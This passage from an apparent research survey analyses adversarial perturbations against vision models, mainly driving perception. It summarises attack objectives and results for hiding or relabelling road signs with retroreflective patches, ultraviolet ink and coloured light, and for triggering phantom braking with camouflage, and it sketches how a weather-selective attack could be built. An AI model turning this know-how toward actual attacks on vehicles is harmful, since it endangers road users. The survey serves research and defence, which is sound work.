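It is not obvious why a single perturbation can fool a model on so many different images, and the reason affects whether a perturbation can be made to work only on snowy ones.

One explanation is that the shortest routes to a different label point in similar directions for many images. For any image, this route runs at right angles to the nearest decision boundary. If the routes for different images pointed in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise with the same effect. In the 2016 experiments, that would have been a length of roughly 20,000 for most images, ten times the 2,000 that the team used. They found that most of the routes they collected lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions changed the label of nearly 38% of new images, compared with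 10% for random noise.

A follow-up, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), turned this into theorems. If the boundaries are flat and the shortest routes fit into m dimensions, there is a direction in which a step proportional to √m changes the label of most images, though some need a step forwards and others a step backwards. Random noise needs a size proportional to √d, where d is the number of values in the image. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388, while √m is 10 if m is 100.

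Flat boundaries did not account for the full effect in real networks, so the team also considered curved ones. In certain directions, the boundary bends back towards the image, so a step that way crosses it sooner than it would cross a flat boundary. The second theorem shows that small universal perturbations exist if many images share these directions. To test this, the researchers estimated the shared curved directions of a small network from only 100 images. Random mixtures of these directions fooled nearly 85% of new images, about as many as the original algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images.

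For a narrower context, this account is encouraging to the attacker. The shortest routes for snowy images are a subset of those for all images, so they need no more dimensions and perhaps fewer. If they fitted into 25 dimensions instead of 100, the flat-boundary theorem would allow a perturbation half as large. Snowy images might also share curved directions that other images lack. (The experiments establish the shared directions for most images, however, and the earlier arithmetic applies here too: "most" may leave out a context that makes up 5% of the data.)

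A perturbation that works only in snow must meet a stricter requirement. Near a flat boundary, a perturbation has no effect on clear-weather images if it is at right angles to all their shortest routes to the boundary. It can still work in snow only if the shortest routes for snowy images include directions that those for clear images lack. Such directions could exist, because an image has far more dimensions than the shared set, but this does not prove that they do. A researcher could check by computing the shared directions separately for snowy and clear images and measuring the angles between the two sets. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made the same comparison between two networks and found that some of the directions nearly coincided.

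### Perturbations as features

The other explanation is less promising for an exclusive attack. Networks recognise objects by features such as textures and edges, and a universal perturbation may itself contain a feature that strongly pushes the network towards some label.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, connected this idea to the geometry. They found that directions in which the boundary curves strongly belong to particular classes. For one network, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes to a picture of a deer turned the label into "frog", and the same stripes worked on nearly any picture. The network's score for a class was approximately a sum of two separate parts:

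score ≈ G(amount of the pattern in the image) + H(everything else in the image)

Adding the stripes changes only G. If the formula holds for driving images, it makes little difference whether "everything else" includes snow.

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) similarly concluded that the image acts like noise added to a universal perturbation, rather than the other way round. They fed a network an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and compared the full lists of class scores. With a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion", the scores for the sum closely followed those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the image. They could also compute effective perturbations from unrelated images. The perturbation dominated less when the attacker did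 not specify a label, so the image, including the weather in it, may have more influence in an untargeted attack.

On this account, a perturbation computed for snow should also work in sunshine, so an attacker should gain little by targeting a narrow context. A third reason to expect this is "neural collapse", in which the network's internal responses to images of one class gather around a common average. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes an attack that exploits it. If a pedestrian in snow and a pedestrian in sunshine end up at nearly the same point inside the network, a change that moves one across a class boundary will probably move the other too.

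An attack could still be selective for a reason unrelated to its design. Suppose a pattern adds 3 points to the score for a wrong label. It will change the output if the correct label leads by 2 points, but not if it leads by 5. If snow makes the network less certain, the same pattern could fool it on most snowy images and few clear ones. A random control pattern of equal strength would help to test for this. If it also causes errors mainly in snow, much of the selectivity comes from the network's weakness in snow rather than from the optimisation.

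Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) ran the closest experiment on narrowing a universal perturbation, in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They used perturbations to give images false labels, trained a new network on those images, and tested it on ordinary images with true labels. The network's accuracy shows how much the perturbations have in common with the subtle features that networks normally learn from. Accuracy was 74.5% with individual perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones.

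They then narrowed the universal perturbations in two ways. Using fewer images weakened the perturbations considerably. In a separate series, accuracy was 19.1% for perturbations computed from 256 images, 34.3% for 16 and 74.5% for a single image. Using less varied images had little effect. Accuracy was 23.9% for perturbations computed from a single class, such as dogs, and 27.1% for those from a single subclass, such as one breed of terrier. If restricting images by weather has a similar effect to restricting them by class, a perturbation computed from many snowy images would still be much like a universal one. However, the experiment did not measure whether other images were still classified correctly under the narrower perturbations, which is the goal of class-restricted attacks.

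## Can one perturbation work on some images and leave others alone?

One perturbation can largely do this if the images show different kinds of object, as Zhang and colleagues showed in *CD-UAP* (class-discriminative universal adversarial perturbation). There is also good evidence that a perturbation's effect can depend on size, brightness or viewpoint, but it comes from perturbations made for one photograph at a time.

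### Attacking some classes and protecting the rest

The two-part loss in *CD-UAP* has one term for the classes that the attacker targets and one for all the others:

L = α · L_target + β · L_other

This is the exclusive objective with object classes in place of weather. L_target is low when the network gets the targeted images wrong, and L_other is low when it gets the other images right. α and β set the weights of the two terms.

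The two parts conflict because the same pixels have to serve both. Zhang and colleagues suspected that a perturbation can lower the score of a correct label more easily than it can raise it, so the attack tends to win. They therefore limited what the attack could gain from any one image. If s_c is the score of the label that the network originally chose, and s_i is the score of any other label, then

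L_target = max( s_c − maxᵢ≠c s_i, 0 )

Suppose the score for "bus" is 4 points higher than the score for "lorry", the next-highest class. The loss is 4, and the optimisation changes the pattern to reduce it. Once the two scores are equal, the loss is 0 and the image stops influencing the pattern. Without this limit, the optimisation would keep lowering the score for "bus", which would harm the images it is supposed to protect.

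The main comparison used CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, 5 of which were targets. Before the attack, the network correctly classified 65.2% of the targeted images and 70.4% of the others. The table shows how many percentage points each group's accuracy dropped. Selectivity is the difference between the two drops.

| Images and loss used | Lost on 5 targeted classes | Lost on other 95 | Selectivity |
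|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted images only | 63.2 | 53.7 | 9.5 |
| Both groups, standard loss without the limit | 60.4 | 50.5 | 9.9 |
| Both groups with the limit, in natural proportions | 8.0 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Both groups with the limit, in equal numbers | 48.8 | 17.3 | 31.5 |

Adding a protecting term therefore achieved almost nothing until the team also limited the attack term. The mix of images mattered too, because in natural proportions there were 19 protected images for every targeted one, and protection outweighed the attack. A driving dataset with 5% snow would have the same imbalance. This is easy to correct, since giving the targeted images 19 times the weight worked nearly as well as using equal numbers (losses of 48.2 and 19.4 points).

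Even the best version became somewhat less effective on the targets, and it still lowered accuracy on the other classes by 17 points. Anyone who tested the network on ordinary images would notice a drop of that size.

Results varied widely between groups of classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a pattern aimed at aircraft lowered one network's accuracy by 78.7 points on aircraft and 16.1 points on everything else. A pattern aimed at "space objects" was barely selective, lowering another network's accuracy by 20.0 points on those objects and 18.5 on the rest. On CIFAR-100, the gap between targeted and other classes fell to about 13 points when the targets were 20 classes spread across the dataset. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the task gets harder as the targeted images become more varied. This suggests that snowy traffic would be hard to target, since a snowy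 street can contain every kind of object that a clear one does.

When the team targeted each of CIFAR-100's 20 groups of related classes in turn, selectivity was highest for large natural outdoor scenes, at 55 to 58 points. This result is more encouraging for the attacker because the label of such a picture, like whether a street looks snowy, depends more on overall appearance than on a single object. However, one group out of 20 is limited evidence.

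Selectivity also drops when the attacker has no access to the target network. The aircraft pattern with a selectivity of 62.6 points on the network it was made on had only 29.3 on a network of a different design. A pattern made on the second network had practically no effect on either group of images when tested on the first.

### The price of protection

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, set a harder task. Their pattern had to make images of one class receive a particular wrong label, such as "turn left ahead" for "turn right ahead" signs, without causing images of other classes to receive that label. They then varied the weight on the loss term that protected the other classes. The table gives the percentage of images that received the chosen wrong label. CIFAR-10 is a simpler dataset related to CIFAR-100, with ten classes.

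| Weight on protection | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, others | ImageNet, targeted | ImageNet, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0 | 68.4 | 98.0 | 60.6 |
| 0.5 | 90.1 | 37.8 | 94.0 | 31.5 |
| 1 | 84.6 | 28.0 | 94.0 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 15.3 | 90.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 29.4 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

On ImageNet, raising the weight from 0.1 to 2 removed most of the side effects and weakened the attack only slightly. At a weight of 10, the attack failed completely. The best weight depends on the data, so one failed attempt to make a snow-only perturbation would not be strong evidence that none exists.

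Road signs gave the cleanest separation. On a collection of German signs, one pattern moved every image of an "end of previous limitation" sign to "end of no passing". It moved only 1.1% of other signs to that label on one network and 1.6% on another. Benz and colleagues attribute this to how little the images of one sign differ from each other. Images of snowy streets differ much more. The percentages also make the attack look more selective than it is, because they count only images that received the chosen wrong label and would omit, for example, a speed limit sign misclassified as some third sign. The accuracy losses in *CD-UAP* include all such errors and are a better guide to how inconspicuous an attack would be.

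In the first of two further experiments relevant to driving, the team confined the pattern to a round patch but let it change the pixels there without limit. For three pairs of classes, the patch moved 80% to 96% of the targeted images to the wrong label, along with 42% to 45% of the others. A patch strong enough to work when printed may therefore be harder to restrict to the targeted images.

The other experiment reduced the number of training images. With 1,000 images per class, the ImageNet attack moved 96.0% of the targeted images and 17.7% of the others. With 50 per class, those figures fell to 50.0% and 2.9%. If weather behaves similarly, a shortage of snowy photographs would weaken the attack without making it more conspicuous.

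### Why it isn't enough to train on the target images

When Benz and colleagues removed the loss term that protected non-targeted images, the pattern moved nearly all the targeted images to the wrong label, along with 98.7% of the other images in CIFAR-10 and 74.5% in ImageNet. The network could tell the classes apart in many ways, but using those differences to spare the other images no longer lowered the loss.

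Universal attacks that use no real images make these side effects less surprising. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) describes a method that draws image-like samples from the perturbation as it develops, so the attacker needs no photographs of the kind being attacked. If a pattern can fool a network on images it was never fitted to, leaving clear-weather images out of the training set does little to protect them.

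Some attacks are named for a class without evidence that they affect only that class. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) simplified a network until it was linear, which reduces each class to a fixed list of pixel weights. Their pattern for a class shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers that class's score relative to the average score of the other classes. It needs no training images and takes seconds to compute. On five ImageNet networks, the patterns changed the labels of 34% to 52% of images in their own classes, compared with 8% to 10% for a random pattern.

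Gupta and colleagues did not report how the patterns affected other classes. They even suggested adding one class's pattern to every image to stop the network from outputting that class. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) still lists the method among class-discriminative attacks. A high success rate on the target class does not show that an attack is selective unless its effect on other classes is also measured.

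A study of medical images, however, suggests that a perturbation may sometimes be selective without a protecting term. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed one pattern for each type of tissue, using only images of that type and no protecting term. Accuracy on new images of the targeted tissue fell from 97.4% to 29.8%. They write that other types were little affected, but give no figure for this in the main text. If they are right, the reason may be that tissue of one type looks fairly uniform.

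The same team also computed a separate pattern for each image. These patterns reduced accuracy on their own images to zero, while accuracy on other images stayed at 95.0%. Such a pattern has little effect on other images only because it overfits one image, so it would not work on new snowy images either.

### One perturbation, several viewing conditions

An object's class stays the same as a car approaches, but its apparent size, brightness and angle all change. Tan, Cai and Asif (2024), in *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, used such changes as a switch. Let T(x; θ) be the image x after a transformation with setting θ, such as resizing to half its width and height (θ = 0.5). The attacker chooses several settings θᵢ, assigns a label yᵢ* to each, and solves

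minimise Σᵢ L( F(T(x + δ; θᵢ)), yᵢ* ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

A perturbed photograph of a dog might be classified as "violin" at half size and "lamp" at one and a half times its size. The attacker can keep the label "dog" at the original size by making it the target for that size. Expectation over transformation instead uses the same wrong label as the target for every transformation.

A pattern tuned to exactly half size might fail at 0.52. Tan and colleagues therefore drew each setting at random from a small interval around the chosen value θ̄ᵢ and minimised the average loss:

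minimise E[ Σᵢ L( F(T(x + δ; θᵢ)), yᵢ* ) ], with θᵢ drawn from θ̄ᵢ − r to θ̄ᵢ + r

For size, blur and brightness, r was 0.1. Each interval acts as a selecting condition, with a little tolerated variation inside it.

Brightness shows how one pattern can hold several attacks. Gamma correction, a common way to adjust brightness, raises each pixel value between 0 and 1 to the power γ. A value of 0.25 becomes 0.50 if γ is 0.5 and about 0.06 if γ is 2. The correction also changes the strength of the perturbation. It multiplies a small change to a pixel of value v by roughly γ · v^(γ−1):

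| Pixel | Multiplier when brightened (γ = 0.5) | Multiplier when darkened (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Dark (0.1) | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Bright (0.9) | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Changes to dark pixels have a larger effect in the brightened image, and changes to bright pixels in the darkened one. The optimisation can use this difference to place a separate attack in each. Resizing can be exploited in a similar way, because shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels, which erases fine patterns but keeps coarse ones.

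The team tested 1,000 photographs on eight classifiers with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Each type of transformation had three settings, and each setting had its own randomly chosen wrong label. An attack counted as successful only if the network output the label assigned to that setting. The table compares ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with ViT-L-32, a transformer.

| Setting | Success on ResNet-50 (%) | Success on ViT-L-32 (%) |
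|---|---|---|
| Size about 0.5 | 87.20 | 61.00 |
| Size about 1.0 | 98.70 | 68.40 |
| Size about 1.5 | 99.60 | 68.70 |
| **Mean for size** | **95.17** | **66.03** |
| Gamma about 0.5 (brighter) | 100.00 | 93.30 |
| Gamma about 1.0 | 96.20 | 91.90 |
| Gamma about 2.0 (darker) | 91.00 | 85.30 |
| **Mean for brightness** | **95.73** | **90.17** |

These averages give only a minimum for how often one pattern worked as intended at all three settings. For size on ResNet-50, the three failure rates add up to 14.5%, so the pattern must have done so in at least 85.5% of cases. For brightness on ViT-L-32, the minimum is 70.5%. For size on ViT-L-32, the failure rates add up to more than 100%, so the averages do not guarantee that any single pattern worked at all three settings.

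Resizing alone also causes mistakes. Without a perturbation, ResNet-50 classified only 69.2% of the half-size images correctly. These accidental mistakes can't explain the results, though, because one would rarely produce the exact label, out of 1,000, that the attacker had assigned.

The method also worked for simulated views from the front, above and below, with mean success rates of 99.5% on ResNet-50 and 77.3% on ViT-L-32. The team made these views by warping a flat photograph, which cannot reveal a new side of an object the way moving the camera can. They also tried up to 25 settings in one perturbation, and the success rate fell as they added more.

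An experiment with object detectors came closest to a perturbation that affects only the targeted images. The perturbation was meant to hide every object in images brightened with a gamma between 0.5 and 0.9, and to leave detection unchanged otherwise. On YOLOv3, it hid 89.1% of objects within that range, and detection accuracy outside it was 91.8%. It worked less well on a transformer-based detector, where the figures were 53.5% and 66.0%. Tan and colleagues present this as a way to protect privacy by hiding people from software that enhances surveillance footage.

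### What separates these results from a weather attack

The perturbations in *CD-UAP* work on new images, but they target images by class. Training teaches a network to tell classes apart, so a perturbation can exploit distinctions that the network already makes. A good driving network should give the same output in snow and sunshine. It may still represent the weather internally, but the experiments with classes don't show that a perturbation can use that information.

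The effect of a transform-dependent perturbation changes with viewing conditions, but each one is made for a single photograph. Computing one with three settings took 2.6 seconds on the team's hardware, which is too slow to make a new one for each frame in a moving car.

Tan and colleagues also add the perturbation before they transform the whole image, so the model receives T(x + δ). If an attacker instead alters the camera's digital images, snow or darkness has already changed the scene, and the model receives T(x) + δ. The perturbation is then the same in all weather, and unless the car's software adjusts the image afterwards, the attacker cannot use the differing effects on dark and bright pixels. Any selectivity has to come from how the network responds to snowy images, just as in *CD-UAP* it comes from how the network responds to different classes.

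A printed pattern is different because light and rain change how it looks, along with everything around it. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reproduces this by pasting the patch into an image before applying simulated rain, fog or darkness to the whole image. The patch in that study is meant to keep working when the weather changes, rather than to work only in certain weather.

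*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to combining the two approaches. It averages the loss over many images, as *CD-UAP* does, and adds a term for each viewing condition, as Tan and colleagues do. This produces one fixed patch for a stop sign that should be harmless until a trigger appears, such as coloured light on the patch or a traffic cone beside the sign.

A digital test used simulated coloured light and 2,000 street images that had not been used to make the patch. One colour was meant to hide the sign and another to make it look like a traffic light. The overall success rate, which also required the detector to behave normally without the light, ranged from 71.9% to 85.9% across three detectors. With a traffic cone as the trigger, the patch switched from harmless to harmful in 90% to 95% of trials on three segmentation networks.

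It was harder to make the patch cause one error without the trigger and a different error with it. With object detectors on driving images, this worked in 48% to 55% of trials, compared with 84% to 88% when the patch only had to switch from harmless to hiding the sign. Jiang and colleagues explain that each added requirement rules out some patches that meet the others.

They also offer a proof that a suitable patch exists, but it shows only that some patch within the budget minimizes the loss. This is true of any continuous loss under such a limit, and that minimum could still be too high for the attack to work. The evidence that these patches work comes from the experiments.

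The triggers in *SwitchPatch* are also simpler than weather. The attacker supplies the light or the cone and knows roughly how it will look beforehand, whereas snow changes the whole scene and looks different from street to street. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a digital perturbation that separates images by weather, scene or dataset the way *CD-UAP* separates them by class. A first experiment could keep the two-part loss of *CD-UAP* and replace the targeted and protected classes with snowy and clear images.

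## Which attacks depend on lighting or viewing angle?

A fixed physical pattern can be harmless under one lighting condition or viewing angle and harmful under another, because light and viewpoint change the pattern's appearance before the camera records it. The attack therefore doesn't require the model to respond differently to different conditions.

### How a fixed object changes its appearance

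The light that a camera records from a matt surface is roughly the light falling on the surface multiplied by the share it reflects. A sticker that reflects 40% of the light, on a sign that reflects 20%, is twice as bright as the sign at both noon and dusk. An ordinary pattern therefore stays largely intact in dimmer light. A pattern that appears only in certain light needs a surface that responds to light differently from its surroundings.

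Retroreflective material is one example. It sends light back towards the source, which is why road signs and safety vests shine in headlights. Suppose a patch and the sign around it reflect daylight equally, but the patch also returns 100 units of headlight to the camera. In strong daylight, when both reflect 2,000 units, the patch is only 5% brighter than the sign. At dusk, when both reflect 20 units, it is six times as bright. (The numbers are invented.)

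Ultraviolet light, which people can't see, can reveal a pattern printed in fluorescent ink, because the ink absorbs it and gives off visible light. Coloured light can also reveal or hide a pattern, because a surface can reflect only the colours that reach it. For example, a red pattern on a white surface is hard to see under red light but looks dark under green light.

Viewpoint affects which parts of an object the camera sees and how much perspective compresses them. With a sheet of small lenses, the picture itself also changes with the viewing direction.

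### Patches that headlights reveal

In *WIP*, a preliminary study from 2024, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues put retroreflective patches of a matching colour on a stop sign. To choose the arrangement, they simulated white reflections on a photograph taken from 5 m straight ahead and searched for the one that most reduced a small object detector's confidence. They then photographed the real sign at night with a headlight on it, 20 times from each position. The table gives the percentage of photographs in which the detector missed the sign.

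| Position | With patches | Without patches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m, straight ahead | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 m, straight ahead | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| 7 m, straight ahead | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 5 m, 30° to one side | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| 5 m, 30° to the other side | 35 | 0 | 35 |

The simulation had predicted 100% success at 7 m. On the real sign, the patches made a difference of one photograph in 20 at that distance, because the detector missed the sign almost half the time even without them. The attack worked best from the position used to design it. The team did not report how often the detector missed the patched sign by day, so these tests cover only the condition in which the patches were meant to work.

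A larger study by the same group, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, included daytime in the objective. If C is the model's confidence in the correct sign, the search tries to

minimise E[ C(night image) − α · C(day image) ]

The first term rewards patches that hide the sign or change its label at night, and the second rewards patches that leave it readable by day. This is the exclusive objective, applied to an attack meant to work only under headlights in the dark. E averages over random changes in lighting and camera angle, as in expectation over transformation. The team weighted the two terms equally (α = 1) and simulated the reflections in 3D graphics software. The software provided no gradient, so they used the model's confidence scores to search for patches.

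Random patches, used as a control, succeeded in at most 24% of trials on any model. Optimised patches succeeded in at least 80% of trials for eight of the ten combinations of sign and model. The two exceptions were stop-sign detectors. One was almost immune, and the other failed only with a larger patch, in 68% of trials.

The team tested the attacks outdoors as evening fell. The attack on a stop sign succeeded in 41.5% of images at 1,170 lux (lux measures the light falling on a surface), 85.9% at 900 lux and 100% at 530 lux, about ten minutes before sunset. On a 65 mph speed-limit sign, the attack succeeded in more than 90% of images in light of up to 4,000 lux, so the daytime term in the objective did not confine that attack to the night. Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest that even a small patch creates a strong contrast on a white sign, and that speed-limit signs are easy to confuse because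 they look similar.

They also point out that drivers use headlights in tunnels and in dull or rainy weather. The relevant condition is therefore any dim light in which headlights are on, not just night, and a test that compared only midday with midnight would miss much of it.

### Distance, and two production cars

The team next filmed the signs from a moving car at 5, 15 and 25 km/h. Success rates for the speed-limit sign were between 96% and 100% at every distance from 15 to 50 m, but those for the stop sign varied more. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across the three speeds, as percentages of frames.

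| Distance to stop sign | Detector | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 45–50 m | 100 | 89.0–94.9 |
| 35–40 m | 94.7–100 | 93.4–98.1 |
| 25–30 m | 64.5–100 | 70.1–98.3 |
| 15–20 m | 44.5–73.5 | 28.0–78.2 |

The paper summarizes these results as above 93% at every distance beyond 35 m. That is slightly too high, because the classifier figures at 25 km/h fell to 87.2% and 89.0% in the two farthest bands.

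Tsuruoka and colleagues attribute the weaker effect at close range to the steeper angle, which reduces the light reaching the patch. The camera's height above the headlight may also matter. Retroreflected light returns toward the headlight in a narrow beam, and a camera half a metre above the headlight is 1.9° off the beam's centre at 15 m but only 0.6° off at 45 m. In a separate test with a stationary camera, raising the camera half a metre above the headlight cut the attack's success rate against the stop-sign classifier to zero. It did not change the success rate against the stop-sign detector or against either model tested on the speed-limit sign.

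Earlier sign-hiding attacks had rarely worked on production cars. Tsuruoka and colleagues tested their patch attack by driving a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan Note past a 30 km/h sign, 20 times each with the patch and 20 times without.

| Car | Sign recognised without patch | Sign recognised with patch | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | 95% | 40% | 55 |
| Nissan Note | 90% | 25% | 65 |

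The success rates in the paper are 60% and 75%, but these include runs in which the cars would have missed the sign anyway. With only twenty runs, the exact figures are uncertain, though a fall from 19 recognitions to 8 is too large to be chance. The team says the attack does better than earlier ones because the patch reflects throughout the approach, so the car never gets the one clear view it needs. However, the cars were moving at only 5 km/h, and the test used a single type of sign.

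### Blocking the reflection with filters

The same study tested a defence that uses polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate. A filter on the headlight lets through only light that vibrates in one direction. Retroreflected light keeps that direction, so a second filter on the camera, turned at right angles to the first, blocks it. Ordinary surfaces scatter the light so that it vibrates in mixed directions, and some of it still reaches the camera.

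At 15 m, the filters reduced the attack's success on stop signs from 100% to 0% for both the detector and the classifier. On the speed-limit sign, they reduced it to 0% for the detector and 25% for the classifier. The models still recognized every unmodified sign correctly.

That is a strong result for a defence that needs no computation, but it was measured at only one distance. Genuine road signs are often retroreflective too, so the filters might make them harder to see from farther away. Each filter also blocks about half of ordinary unpolarised light, which is a significant drawback at night. Tsuruoka and colleagues did not test patches designed to get past the filters, but they expect some could.

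### Light that the attacker supplies

*ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses fluorescent ink that is nearly transparent until an attacker shines an ultraviolet lamp on it, so the attacker can choose when the attack happens and which car it affects. Like the retroreflective patches, the attack requires access only to the target model's outputs.

In digital tests, a trial counted as a success only if the classifier read the sign correctly without the ultraviolet light and incorrectly with it. Patterns optimised for each sign succeeded in 99% to 100% of trials on eight classifiers, and in 69% to 95% when transferred to a different classifier.

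For the outdoor tests, the team recorded video with a Tesla's cameras and passed it to research models on a computer. They did not use the Tesla's own sign recognition. The table gives success rates across the models at three levels of surrounding light.

| Surrounding light | Inventing a sign (%) | Hiding a sign (%) | Changing a sign's label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98.3–98.7 | 87.8–91.6 | 98.9–100 |
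| 1,000 lux | 88.3–95.2 | 64.9–69.2 | 92.2–94.3 |
| 3,000 lux | 83.4–89.6 | 25.9–31.5 | 74.6–84.1 |

The attack is designed to work only when the lamp is on, but in practice it also needs dim surroundings, because daylight makes the glow hard to see. How dim they must be depends on the error the attacker wants. Hiding a real sign works mainly in the evening, while creating a false sign on a blank board still works in fairly bright light. In a further trial, Yuan and colleagues switched the lamp on for one passing vehicle and off for the others. The classifier read the sign normally when the lamp was off and mostly misread it when the lamp was on.

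*SwitchPatch* uses coloured light instead, and its patch is always visible. When Jiang and colleagues printed the patch and filmed it from a small robot vehicle, its overall success rate fell from at least 71.9% in simulation to between 36.7% and 48.7%. One colour hid the sign in at least 96% of trials, but the other made a detector report a traffic light in only 59% to 69%. Without coloured light, the detectors were right 84% to 94% of the time.

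Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between real and simulated light, and brightness appears to matter greatly. In simulation, reducing both colours to a quarter of their strength cut success on one detector from 84.7% to 0.3%. Outdoors, too strong a light could also stop the traffic-light attack from working. The patch therefore responds to a fairly narrow range of colour and brightness, and the team acknowledges it works less well by day.

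They also tested how many conditions one patch could handle. With seven colours, each assigned its own error, the patch met every requirement in 4.7% of trials, and with eight it never did. A single pattern meant to produce separate errors in snow, rain, fog and darkness would probably face a similar limit.

The method also works on objects other than signs. With the patch on the back of a parked car, one colour made models underestimate the car's distance in 31% to 71% of frames, and another made them overestimate it in 27% to 46%.

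### Signs that change with the viewing angle

An early attack that depended on viewing angle, described in *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), used lenticular printing, the technique behind postcards whose picture changes as they tilt. The printer cuts two pictures into strips, alternates them and covers them with narrow lenses, so that each picture is visible from a different range of angles. The idea was that a driver and a camera at different heights would see different road signs, so the attack could work even if the model correctly classified the sign the camera saw.

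The team made three such signs and photographed them indoors with a phone from 1.9 m away, at angles of 8°, 25° and 33°. The classifier labeled each sign as the picture visible from that angle, with full confidence. On all three signs, the picture changed between 8° and 25° but not between 25° and 33°, which matched the optical theory for these lenses. The drive-by success rates above 90% in the same paper are for its other attacks.

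The classifier correctly identified the sign in the camera's image, and a person standing where the camera was would also have read the "wrong" sign. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore don't count the method as an adversarial example, and they note that training a model on adversarial images doesn't protect against it.

The attack is much harder on a road, where the driver and camera see a sign from nearly the same angle. According to the theory, their lines of sight must differ by at least 12.5°. If their heights differ by half a metre and the sign is level with the driver's eyes, the difference is only 1.4° at 20 m and does not reach 12.5° until about 2.3 m from the sign, when the car has nearly passed it. A lenticular sign could more plausibly show one picture to cars straight ahead and another to cars far to one side, but the 2018 experiment did not test this.

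### A parked car that appears to move

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) exploits the steady change in viewing angle as a self-driving car passes another vehicle. The camouflage makes the detector place the vehicle slightly closer to the car's path with each frame. The tracking software treats these shifts as movement, the prediction software forecasts that the vehicle will cut in, and the planner brakes.

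An error of constant size would not do this, because it would only make the vehicle seem to stand or drive in a slightly different place. Let dₖ be the distance by which the attack shifts the detected vehicle in frame k, measured in the attacker's chosen direction, and let s be the desired increase from one frame to the next. The main part of the objective is

maximise Σ dₖ − λ Σ (dₖ₊₁ − dₖ − s)²

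The first sum rewards large shifts, the second penalises uneven ones, and λ sets the balance. Shifts of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 m have the same total as three shifts of 0.4 m, but with s = 0.2 only the three equal shifts incur a penalty. A further term keeps the vehicle's apparent size, direction and detection confidence close to normal, so that the software still treats it as a real vehicle.

The team tested the method by adding the camouflage to vehicles in images from 220 scenarios in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. For the 120 scenarios with an SUV or saloon ahead on the right, they repeatedly optimised one camouflage on four-fifths of a group and tested it on the remaining fifth. The average shifts over three frames were 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 m. The planning software braked hard in 55.3% of cases with one set of tracking, prediction and planning programs, and in 62.2% with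 another.

The paper's headline figure of 87.5% is much weaker evidence. It represents seven successes in eight scenarios with a van, and the team had optimised the camouflage on those same scenarios.

Changes in viewing angle matter to the attack. When the team stopped selecting sequences with a large change of viewing angle, the final shift fell from 0.68 to 0.48 m on one detector. Hard braking fell from 57.5% to 35.0% with the first set of programs and from 65.0% to 51.7% with the second. Some of the effect evidently remains with smaller changes in angle. The main results include no random control pattern, so they don't show how much braking an ordinary colourful paint scheme would cause.

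The camouflage hardly transfers between models. On a detector it was not optimised for, the final shift was at most 0.13 m. Ju and colleagues have not tested it on a real vehicle, where dirt, reflections and imperfect printing could disturb shifts of a few tens of centimetres.

### Which of these attacks are contextual?

The table shows how fully each attack meets the requirements for a contextual perturbation and for an exclusive one, and whether its condition occurs in ordinary driving.

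| Attack | Source of the condition | Does one pattern work across scenes? | Effect outside the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retroreflective patches, 2024 | Natural: headlights at night | Tested on one sign from five positions | Not measured |
| Retroreflective patches, 2025 | Natural: headlights in dim light | Tested on several approaches to each type of sign | Partly measured: 41.5% success at 1,170 lux on a stop sign, over 90% at 4,000 lux on a speed-limit sign |
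| *ITPATCH* | Attacker's ultraviolet lamp | Fitted to each sign, then tested at several distances and angles | Measured: normal reading required for success in digital tests |
| *SwitchPatch* | Attacker's coloured light | Yes, on 2,000 new street images in simulation; one road outdoors | Measured: 84–94% correct outdoors |
| *DARTS* lenticular signs | Natural: height or angle of the camera | Tested indoors only | Measured: the other picture read correctly |
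| *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* | Natural: passing another vehicle | Yes, on new scenarios of the same kind | Partly measured: weaker when the angle changes less |

The retroreflective patches of 2025 come closest to an exclusive contextual perturbation. Every car encounters the condition that triggers them, the objective covers both when that condition is present and when it is absent, and the attack affected two production cars. Their weakness is that the boundary between the two cases is gradual for one sign and extends well into daylight for the other.

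The evidence of selectivity is better for attacks that use a lamp, partly because it is easier to collect. A researcher can switch the lamp off and film the same sign again a moment later, whereas comparing dusk with midday also changes the shadows, the sky and the camera's exposure. However, an attacker's lamp is a poor match for a driving condition such as snow, because the condition it creates exists only while the attacker is present. Sorting a car's driving records by weather or time of day would therefore not reveal this weakness.

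### When training plants the response

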